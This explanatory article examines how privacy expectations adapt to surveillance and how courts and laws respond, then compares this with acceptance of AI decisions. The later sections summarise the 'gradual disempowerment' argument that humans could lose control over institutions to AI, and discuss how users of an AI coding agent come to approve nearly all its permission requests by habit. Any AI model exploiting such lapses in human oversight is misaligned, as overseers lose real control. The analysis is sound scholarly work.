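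A simple model shows how much depends on whether people adapt. The model is this reference's own and does not appear in *Privacy Nicks*. It measures surveillance on an arbitrary scale. In each period, governments and companies can exceed the level of surveillance that people expect by at most k, because courts or voters would stop anything larger. People then close a share λ of the gap between what they expected and what they got. If surveillance always goes to the limit, the gap is k, so the expected level rises by λk each period, and the limit rises with it. Starting from an expected level of zero, surveillance in period t is:

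S = k + (t − 1) × λk

With k = 1 and λ = 0.5, surveillance is 1 in the first period. People come to expect 0.5, so surveillance can reach 1.5 in the second period and 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 by the tenth. Nobody could have introduced that level in a single step, since it is more than five times the original limit. If people never adapt (λ = 0), surveillance stays at 1.

| Period | People never adapt (λ = 0) | People close half the gap (λ = 0.5) | People adapt fully (λ = 1) |
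|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan make the same point in *Privacy Nicks*. They write that Americans would probably have rejected the combination of street cameras and facial surveillance as too invasive if they had encountered both at the same time.

Stricter enforcement slows the rise in surveillance but does not stop it. Halving k to 0.5 halves the tenth-period level to 2.75. Weakening the link between law and expectations is more effective. Suppose k is back at 1 and judges measure it from a point halfway between what people expect and a fixed standard of zero. Surveillance still rises at first but levels off at 2, however quickly people adapt. If judges give expectations 90 percent of the weight, it levels off at 10. A court can therefore consult public expectations without allowing surveillance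 to rise indefinitely, as long as it also gives some weight to a fixed standard.

The model leaves out scandals and elections, and it assumes that whoever runs the surveillance always goes as far as the limit allows. It also treats λ as a constant, although people may adapt to one technology and turn against another. If living with a technology makes people stricter about it, λ is negative and the limit tightens.

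### Whether expectations follow rulings

Critics have long called Harlan's test circular. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, wrote in 1979 that whether someone expects privacy "will depend on what the legal rule is". A year earlier, in Rakas v. Illinois, the Supreme Court had said that expectations must have a source outside the Fourth Amendment, such as property law or shared social understandings. Relying on those social understandings avoids the circularity only if they do not simply follow court rulings.

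The law professors Kugler and Strahilevitz noted in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017) that nearly every scholar who had written about circularity assumed it was a real obstacle, and that nobody had tested this assumption. They did so with Riley, the 2014 ruling on phone searches. Because the justices heard the case late in their term, a decision was almost certain by the end of June, and the researchers could survey Americans just before and just after it. The ruling was also unanimous and surprising, and it led the evening news on two of the three main networks, which made it a strong test of whether a Fourth Amendment decision can change expectations.

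They surveyed a new sample two weeks before the ruling and again one week, one year and two years after it. Participants imagined that police had arrested someone for possessing cocaine or for attempted murder. They considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading the text messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening a backpack. For each search, participants said whether the person would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant.

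| Survey | People | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | Expectation of privacy in the phone (1 to 5) | Share of physical searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before Riley | 700 | 0.66 | 2.79 | 0.48 |
| One week after | 751 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| One year after | 1,399 | 0.66 | 2.74 | 0.47 |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 0.65 | 2.78 | 0.48 |

Beliefs about phone searches moved toward the ruling within a week but returned to their starting point within a year. Beliefs about physical searches, which Riley did not address, never changed significantly. The initial shift came entirely from the 40 percent of respondents who said they had heard of the decision. They thought 77 percent of the phone searches needed a warrant, while everyone else thought 68 percent did. A year later, only 21 percent said they had heard of it, and their answers were no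 longer more protective than other respondents' answers.

Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that expectations are hard to change, and that judges can safely use surveys as evidence of what society considers private. But the figures are equally consistent with most people never having learned of the Riley ruling and the rest having forgotten it. Two years after Riley required police to get a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, the public was no more likely to believe that police needed one than before the case. When the researchers told participants about the ruling at the end of the survey, those who had not heard of it raised their estimate from 67 to 84 percent. Kugler and Strahilevitz discount this result because people tend to repeat what a survey has just told them.

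Their two main questions are also factual, asking what a person would expect the police to do and what the Constitution permits. Neither asks what the police should be entitled to do, so the survey could not show whether Riley changed anyone's normative expectations.

Riley expanded privacy rights, whereas the worry about circularity is mostly that the law will reduce them. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might respond differently to a loss of rights. They hoped that Carpenter, then pending, might test this, and predicted that expectations about cell tower records would be much the same in 2019 whatever the Court decided. But Carpenter also expanded privacy rights, so it could not show how people respond to losing them.

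The best evidence they cite on losses is an older survey, published in 1993 by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, in which people rated police examination of bank records as highly intrusive. The Supreme Court had allowed such searches without a warrant since Miller in 1976. Seventeen years later, the public still did not see the practice as harmless, but without a survey from 1976 nobody can say whether objections had weakened.

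### Expectations that did fall

Kugler and Strahilevitz also asked whether other police practices would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Most scores hardly changed. Tracking a car by GPS scored 3.53 before Riley and 3.50 two years later, and using a fake cell tower to locate a phone went from 3.16 to 3.14. But facial recognition fell from 2.67 to 2.47, and remotely switching on a suspect's laptop webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75. Obtaining emails from an internet provider, which they first asked about just after Riley, also fell, from 3.26 to 3.07. None of the scores rose significantly.

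The researchers present these declines as further evidence against circularity. Riley strengthened privacy, so if people were following the Court, their expectations should have risen in the week after the ruling. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out that people adapt to surveillance practices. People can follow a ruling only if they hear what the judges decided, but they can adapt to a practice just by encountering a technology or hearing that others use it. The falling score for facial recognition is what adaptation would produce.

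It is weak evidence of adaptation, however. The researchers give several reasons for caution about the wording and samples:

- They came to believe that some of the original questions biased people's answers, so from 2015 they gave part of the sample revised versions. The figures above include only people who saw the original wording.
- Some of the original questions, including the one about webcams, called the target a "suspect", which lowers expectations of privacy. The one about facial recognition described police checking fans at the Super Bowl against images of known terrorists.
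- The 2016 sample matched the population's education more closely. About 11 percent had not finished high school, compared with 2 percent in 2014. The researchers adjusted for this statistically.

A biased question can still show a trend if the bias stays the same between surveys. But answers to a question about terrorists may be unusually sensitive to the news, and the 2016 survey followed the attacks in Paris, San Bernardino and Orlando. The changes were also small. The survey a person took explained less than 1 percent of the variation in answers about facial recognition and webcams.

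Exposure is a poor explanation for the largest decline. Hardly anyone in 2016 knew of police having switched on their webcam, so few people can have got used to it. Based on these data, the model's λ appears to be near zero for tracking cars and phones, and perhaps small and positive for facial recognition.

Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that expectations might shift over ten or twenty years as people notice what the police do. They doubt that this happens often, because most police searches are invisible to the public, but they say that if expectations do change over a generation to reflect new realities, "this is to the public's credit". Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan regard that same change as the harm. Better surveys could settle how fast expectations change, but not whether a slow decline means that people are learning to live with technology or losing something they ought to keep.

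### When knowledge itself reduces protection

Legal protection for privacy can shrink as the public learns more about technology, even if nobody's standards change. Tokson (2016), in *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy*, showed that judges often decide whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable by asking what society knows about a technology, and usually answer from their own intuition. If people know that phone companies record their location, a judge may conclude that they have knowingly exposed that information.

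Tokson points out that this turns political advocacy against itself, because a campaign that warns people about a surveillance program also supplies evidence that they knew about it. In 2026, news coverage taught most American voters that license plate readers existed, and many of them objected. That coverage would strengthen a claim to privacy if a judge asked what people object to, but weaken it if the judge asked what they know.

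### Whether the slope is real

William Simon, a law professor, argues in Boston Review that slippery slope arguments can be made against "virtually any kind of law enforcement", since most of it infringes privacy and officials could abuse most of their powers. He would ask instead whether a practice is good at identifying wrongdoers, whether it spreads its burdens fairly, and whether officials answer for how they use it. Electronic surveillance can do well on these tests. A red-light camera can record only the cars that run the light, whereas a police officer at the same corner sees everyone and may stop drivers selectively.

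Simon is right that a frightening endpoint doesn't by itself make the first step wrong. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan accept in *Privacy Nicks* that anyone who predicts a slippery slope must name the mechanism and explain why nobody will stop it in time. Besides the psychological causes, they use a mechanism based on cost, proposed by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Suppose 40 percent of a town's voters want police to have facial recognition, 40 percent oppose it over privacy, and 20 percent oppose it only because of the cost. The town votes it down but buys ordinary cameras. Ten years later, adding facial recognition to those cameras costs almost nothing, so the 20 percent switch sides and the proposal passes 60 to 40.

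Nobody in this town has lowered their standard of privacy, and a poll on privacy would have shown no change. The town has still slid toward more surveillance, starting with its purchase of cameras, which many privacy-minded voters may have supported. Requiring the council to vote again before adding new functions would not prevent this, because the second vote would pass. Only a commitment made when the town bought the cameras could prevent it, and a later council might repeal that commitment.

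Another problem with Simon's tests is that they apply to one practice at a time, so a hundred practices could each pass while together allowing the police to follow anyone. He could reply that officials should assess the whole system, but American law rarely makes anyone responsible for doing so.

Another objection is that the decline of privacy norms may not be inevitable. Tokson and Waldman (2021) argue in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* that social norms are never settled, because people constantly contest them, and that the law can help to change them in either direction. Early limits on where people could smoke helped to make smoking less acceptable, which made stricter limits possible. The Supreme Court helped to spread norms of equality for gay people when it struck down laws against sodomy in 2003. Norms about surveillance may be equally open to change.

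Tokson and Waldman criticize judges for treating current norms as settled, which can build old prejudices into constitutional law. They also criticize judges who wait for norms to form before ruling on a new technology, as the Supreme Court did in a 2010 case about a public employer that read its employees' text messages. While courts wait, companies that profit from data are designing the products and encouraging people to share. Police then extend familiar equipment to new uses, and judges tend to notice only the small extra step. In 2008, for example, a federal appeals court relied on Smith, a case about dialed telephone numbers, to allow agents to monitor a person's internet and email traffic.

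The claim that law reshapes norms seems to conflict with the finding that Riley changed beliefs for less than a year. The difference may be that smoking bans changed what people saw every day in restaurants and offices, while Riley changed something only arrested people encounter. If so, law influences expectations mainly by changing visible practice, and a limit on street cameras should affect public attitudes more than a warrant rule that few people notice. Tokson and Waldman also define norms as established practices with social approval, not the attitudes that surveys measure, so the claim and the finding are partly about different things.

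### Standards that do not depend on what people expect

If privacy expectations can fall, one remedy is to make the right to privacy independent of them. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan illustrate this with Winston Smith, who keeps a secret diary in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He knows that the police will probably find it, so he has no descriptive expectation of privacy, but his claim that they have no business reading it is still just as valid.

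The Supreme Court recognized the problem in a footnote to Smith v. Maryland. It imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court wrote that if influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" had conditioned people's expectations, those expectations could play no meaningful role in deciding what the Fourth Amendment protects, and a "normative inquiry would be proper".

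The footnote guards against a sudden and open attack on privacy. According to Kugler and Strahilevitz, the federal government has never done anything so brazen, and the nearest example they found is the compulsory screening of airline passengers' baggage, which began in January 1973, when most Americans could not afford to fly regularly. With gradual change, there is no announcement for a court to point to, and much of the change comes from companies selling things that people want. In the model, the footnote would stop a single jump to 5.5 but not ten small steps to the same level. The footnote did not help the defendant in Smith either, because the Court held his familiarity with telephone bills against him.

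Some justices look to property law instead for a standard that doesn't change, as Gorsuch did in Chatrie. Marinotti (2022), in *Escaping Circularity*, doubts that property law provides one. The justices usually describe property as a bundle of separate rights that lawmakers can rearrange to suit new policies. If so, asking whether data is someone's property is circular, because the answer depends on how the law defines property. Marinotti proposes a firmer definition, but he ties it partly to social practice and shared expectations, which can also change.

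### Canada and the European Court of Human Rights

Canada's Supreme Court has gone further than its U.S. counterpart. In R. v. Tessling (2004), it called the expectation of privacy "a normative rather than a descriptive standard" and added that people who fear the police have bugged their telephone do not lose their right to object. Under this test, a government cannot reduce a right by leading people to expect less privacy.

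The result in Tessling protected privacy less than the principle did. Police had flown over a man's house with an infrared camera to look for heat from marijuana lamps, much as American agents had scanned a house from a car in Kyllo. The Canadian judges unanimously found no search, because the crude heat images of the time revealed so little about life inside. They said they would consider better cameras when police used them. Three years earlier, the American court had protected the homeowner under a test that depends partly on which devices the public uses.

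Two decades later, the normative test had more effect. In R. v. Bykovets (2024), police investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor store in Calgary asked the store's payment processor for the buyers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. By five votes to four, the court ruled that this was a search, because an IP address can lead the police to everything a person does online. American courts had mostly reached the opposite conclusion by applying the third-party doctrine.

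A normative test, which asks what privacy people ought to have, protects people from their own falling expectations but leaves them dependent on what judges value. Judges carry phones and walk past cameras too, and Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan warn in *Privacy Nicks* that current technology shapes their sense of what counts as an egregious violation, as it does everyone else's. Judges applying the test may therefore start from expectations that have already shifted.

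The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, gives expectations a smaller role. When it applies the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, it treats a person's reasonable expectation of privacy as significant but not necessarily conclusive. The main question is whether an intrusion was lawful and "necessary in a democratic society". In S. and Marper v. United Kingdom (2008), the court ruled unanimously that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who had never been convicted. Under this test, the government could not have justified keeping them by showing that the public was used to the database.

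In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the court applied the same approach to facial recognition. Moscow police had used the technology to identify a man who rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and apparently to find and arrest him a few days later. The court held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester violated his rights. Russia had already left the Convention system, so the ruling had little practical effect for him.

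Government practice, rather than public opinion, can lower even this standard, because the judges give governments less freedom when most other European states have rejected a practice. In the DNA case, they noted that England, Wales and Northern Ireland were alone in keeping such records indefinitely. If more governments had done the same, the judges could not have made that argument. In Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021), the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, subject to safeguards, at a time when several of them openly did so. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who disagreed with much of the ruling, wrote that it had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

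### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act takes a more specific approach. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
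- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before allowing any of these uses. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. The limit was already looser than many legislators had wanted, since the European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban on live use that had none of these exceptions.

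Governments are now using the exceptions. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) describes a political dispute over Italy's plans in the summer of 2026, and McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reports that the country had switched on live facial recognition by October 1. The rule was never a complete ban, so this does not show that it failed. But cameras installed to find kidnapped children can also be used to find other people, and limiting that use will depend on judges refusing particular requests.

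The EU's AI Act is weaker on recorded footage than on live video. Police may run facial recognition on images after the event, which the Act classes as high-risk rather than prohibited. In 2025, Hungary banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the Act, and much of the argument was about how quickly police must search an image for the search to count as live.

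In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, published in its official journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The package added two paragraphs to the Act's list of prohibitions, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The additions in the provisional agreement included a ban on sexualized deepfakes of people who had not consented, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*.

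The package also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including biometric ones. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). Until then, police can search recorded footage without the Act's high-risk safeguards, although data protection law still applies. The Act's prohibitions have held so far, but people may get used to permitted uses of facial recognition before these safeguards take effect.

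### American bans and their exceptions

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan prefer outright bans because a ban restricts a practice "no matter how acclimated people become to being watched". They cite as examples San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville in Massachusetts and Portland in Oregon, which restricted facial recognition in 2019 and 2020. Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

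Several cities and states soon loosened their bans on facial recognition. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because it had accidentally outlawed buying iPhones that unlock by scanning their owner's face. City employees still had to unlock the phones with a passcode. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for investigations of violent crime in July 2022. Virginia required its legislature's approval for local police use in 2021, and a year later let police use the technology under set conditions. Vermont imposed a statewide ban in 2020 and made an exception the next year for investigations of child sexual exploitation.

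Familiarity probably did not cause these reversals. They came within about two years, in places where police were not supposed to be using the technology, so residents had little chance to get used to it. Supporters in New Orleans and Virginia pointed to violent crime, which had risen sharply across the country in 2020. The exception is San Francisco, where the supervisors amended their ban because facial recognition had become a standard feature of an ordinary product. The theory of privacy nicks predicts this kind of pressure, though the supervisors conceded very little.

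Police also found ways around bans that were still in force. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighboring forces to run searches they were barred from running themselves. A year later, it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned passing faces. The city's rules did not allow this use, and the police suspended the automatic alerts.

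New Orleans loosened its rule once by a public vote and then, in effect, again without one. The ordinance did not prevent the alerts, but because of the limit it set, once reporters learned of them the city council could ask why the police had ignored that limit, without having to establish what residents had come to expect.

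## Comparing accepted surveillance with accepted AI decisions

Critics of surveillance fear that the public will accept in small steps what it would have refused all at once. Some researchers have a similar fear about artificial intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through incremental advances in AI, without any sudden takeover. If people get used to being watched, perhaps they also get used to letting machines decide who receives a benefit or a loan.

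### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people's interests, however imperfectly. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people. A government funded by its citizens' taxes gains from educating them, and it has to avoid orders that its soldiers and police would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence."

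AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. If machines do most of the work, companies pay less in wages, and people have less to spend and less leverage when they strike. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company whose managers insist on reviewing every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defenses may fall behind one that doesn't.

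Remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, and a worse one, in which they struggle to get land, energy and other necessities. They think the loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

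This argument is about competition, so it doesn't require anyone's standards to fall. A hospital manager may dislike AI decisions as much as ever and still adopt them because the hospital across town did. Evidence about whether the public objects to AI decisions or is getting used to them therefore doesn't settle whether the argument is right. Habituation matters in a narrower way, because people who had stopped minding AI decisions would be less likely to vote or organize against their adoption.

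### Norms and surveillance in this literature

Kulveit and colleagues say little about habituation. They write that societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" against the dangers of new technologies, as people have gradually become more aware of spam and social media addiction. On this account, exposure makes people warier, but AI may change culture faster than wariness can grow. They also note that some people are trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI, a deliberate attempt to loosen a norm. The remedies they list include norms in favor of human agency, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since companies and countries will have strong incentives to get around them.

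They mention surveillance only as a power that AI gives states, which could use it to stop unrest before it starts. They do not compare getting used to cameras with getting used to AI decisions. They quote Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog scenario", in which small harms from AI wear down a society's resilience until some event makes it collapse. Although the boiling frog is a familiar image of habituation, Kasirzadeh uses it to describe weakened economic and political structures, which can fail without anyone's standards changing.

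*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The spread of surveillance has been interrupted. City councils have canceled license plate reader contracts, and Google stopped updating its German street pictures for years. If AI meets similar resistance, proponents of gradual scenarios will need to explain why that resistance fails.

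The closest thing to a comparison is Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, for which Pew asked experts in 2022 whether people would control important decisions in 2035. A common theme among the pessimists was that people value convenience and will keep letting opaque systems decide for them. Luis Germán Rodríguez Leal, a researcher at the Central University of Venezuela, expected the data economy to extend both surveillance and control, and said its promoters present the loss of agency as unstoppable. The co-founder of a nonprofit described a shifting baseline, writing that young people who grew up with easy online services "have no idea what they are missing".

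People who already worried about technology companies made these predictions. They treat surveillance and automated decisions as parts of one business model, which is different from arguing that people respond to both in the same way.

### Five premises

For the record on privacy to be a good guide to AI, five things would have to be true of both surveillance and AI decisions:

1. Each step is small and useful.
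2. Exposure lowers people's objections.
3. The limits on the practice follow what people currently expect.
4. People cannot easily see how much they have lost in total.
5. Going back becomes more costly over time.

### Useful steps, chosen and imposed

AI assistance fits the premise of small, useful steps better than most surveillance does. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter chose to do so, gets the letter, and can write the next one herself, whereas a driver whose car passes a license plate reader gets little direct benefit and nobody asked her permission.

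The most important difference between the two cases is that people can stop using an AI tool, so its rising use is better evidence of approval than a rising number of cameras. This also means that many people who delegate to AI are giving up something of their own, such as the choice of words in their email, whereas a camera's owner takes something from others.

But many AI decisions are imposed. A family claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment, does not choose how the government assesses its claim. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024, found that only 18 percent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits and 24 percent of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. People assessed in this way are much like drivers who pass plate readers without noticing them. Kulveit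 and colleagues write mostly about institutions that hand decisions over to AI, so imposed decisions matter more to their argument than chosen ones.

Many Americans seem willing to accept some help from AI but want more control over it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found in 2025 that 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities, though only 13 percent would accept a lot of help. It also found that 57 percent felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The share who wanted more control had risen from 55 to 61 percent in a year.

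People may also have less choice over time about whether to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI handles much of social and cultural life, people who avoid it will be at a growing disadvantage. The Supreme Court made a similar point about phones in Carpenter. A survey that records only whether people use AI can't show when they no longer have a choice.

### Whether concern falls as use rises

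If exposure lowers objections, concern about AI should have fallen as people started using it. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table combines the results, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), with Pew's separate figures on the use of ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot.

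| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Two changes in wording affect the table, but neither matters much here, because nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the question on concern stayed the same. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, according to Pew Research Center's published questionnaire (2026). In 2026, Pew also changed how it asked about ChatGPT.

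Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then barely changed for three years while the share of adults who used ChatGPT more than doubled. Americans as a whole became neither more nor less concerned as more of them used it.

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points from 2023 to 2026, and younger adults are the heaviest users of AI. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points, probably too much to be due to chance. The share of that group who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7 to 8 percent, so most of the movement was toward mixed feelings. Habituation would produce this shift, but so would learning that AI does less harm than people had feared.

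Pew's question is also imprecise for this purpose because it is about AI in daily life and doesn't mention decisions. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Growing fear for jobs could have hidden a decline in objections to AI decisions, or the reverse.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reported on a November 2022 survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, in which 44 percent were concerned about the use of AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Two years later, 59 percent were concerned and 47 percent saw this use as beneficial. For AI that assesses loan applications, the perceived benefits still outweighed the concerns, but by less than in 2022.

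The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that the two waves questioned different people and that only the second covered Northern Ireland. People in Northern Ireland made up about 4 percent of the sample, so including them could have raised the figure by only about two points, even if all of them were concerned. Other differences between the samples may have mattered more, but they would have to be large to account for a 15-point rise.

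In the same survey in 2024, 63 percent were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, and 65 percent said that procedures for appealing such decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. When asked to weigh accuracy against explanations, 62 percent thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, including 37 percent who thought humans should make the decisions. Only 8 percent put accuracy first. These preferences had changed little since 2022. People aged 55 and over were the most likely to insist on human decisions, whereas those aged 18 to 34 more often accepted getting an explanation only sometimes. This age gap is consistent with a shifting baseline, although it also appeared in the survey's first wave.

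The British government's tracker seems at first to show the public warming to AI, with optimism apparently tripling in a year. In 2023, 14 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25 percent expected a negative one and 58 percent were neutral, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. A year later, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported 43 percent positive, 33 percent negative and about 20 percent neutral.

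Opinion rarely moves that far in a year, and pessimism rose as well, so the department more likely changed how it grouped the answers. Respondents in 2024 chose a number from 0 to 10. If analysts count 3 to 7 as neutral one year and only 5 the next, the neutral share falls even if nobody changes their mind.

Another question in the tracker asks people to pick the three areas in which governments most need to manage AI carefully. Fewer people chose healthcare, policing and social care in 2024 than in 2022, and more chose banking, self-driving cars and welfare benefits. DSIT suggests that confidence may be growing in the areas that lost votes. But each person could pick only three areas, so an area can also lose votes because another has become more worrying.

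The largest survey measures the level of trust in AI but not how it has changed over time. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

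More recent British figures suggest that AI use is common and so are doubts about it. DSIT's 2025–26 engagement survey found that the share of adults who had used generative AI in the previous three months ranged from 51 percent in North East England to 69 percent in London, while 74 percent worried that its information might be inaccurate. Responsible AI UK (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 2,055 adults. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 percent of them said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

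In Britain, concern about AI decisions rose during two years in which chatbots became common, and in the United States, concern about AI stayed high as use grew. If mere exposure reduced concern, it should have fallen in both countries. But few British people knew that AI was assessing benefit claims, so their growing concern can't have come from living with that system, and it may rise or fall once they have experience of it.

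### What experienced users let AI agents do

People may tell pollsters one thing about AI and do another, as they do with personal data. The best record of what they let AI do without supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much independence users gave the agent, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

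Claude Code at that time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were giving more freedom to systems that could already handle it.

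Anthropic thought this suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". It also noted that some users, once they knew the product, were simply changing a default that had never suited them.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. Someone who had stopped paying attention would not do that, so this is evidence against pure habituation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Some of the extra interruptions probably replaced refusals.

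The comparison also leaves out people who quit. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code and 20 of them turn approvals off immediately. If 50 of the other 80 quit because they find the tool tiresome or risky, the share with approvals off doubles to 40 percent (20 of 50), even though nobody has come to trust Claude more. Distinguishing growing trust from the effect of people quitting requires following the same users from their first session.

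Later evidence points toward habituation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them "can become habitual". The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them for harmful actions, and each approves 97 percent. One reads the requests and refuses 30, including all ten harmful ones. The other refuses 30 at random without reading them, which will usually stop none of the ten.

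Anthropic responded by relying less on manual review. It made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without stopping to ask, the default for most subscribers. Anthropic says auto mode did as well as or better than manual review on every measure it tested. If so, users who stopped checking each step gave up little safety. But Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in people using it for longer, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

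Growing delegation to Claude Code probably reflects both earned trust and habituation. Programmers are unusually well placed to learn whether an agent deserves trust, because faulty code often fails when run. But Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users averaged 20 hours a week, and few people can stay alert to routine requests for that long. A researcher could measure the balance between trust and habit by mixing harmless but wrong actions into the requests and counting how many new and experienced users catch. If experienced users catch more, they have learned something from use, but if they catch fewer while approving as readily, they are approving from habit.

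### Limits and what they follow

European law on automated decisions does not depend on people's expectations, whereas American search law partly does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated refusal of credit can qualify. Someone who has assumed for years that computers make such decisions has the same right as someone who is shocked to find out.

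A rule of this kind sets limits that don't depend on what people expect. In the model of λ and k, the level of surveillance can keep rising because limits follow expectations. But the rule allows automated decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents, and people who feel they have no alternative will often consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

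The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, because an official who approves 97 percent of a machine's recommendations has formally made each decision. European data protection authorities hold that token human involvement doesn't count, but an investigator would have to show that it was token, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to prove that.

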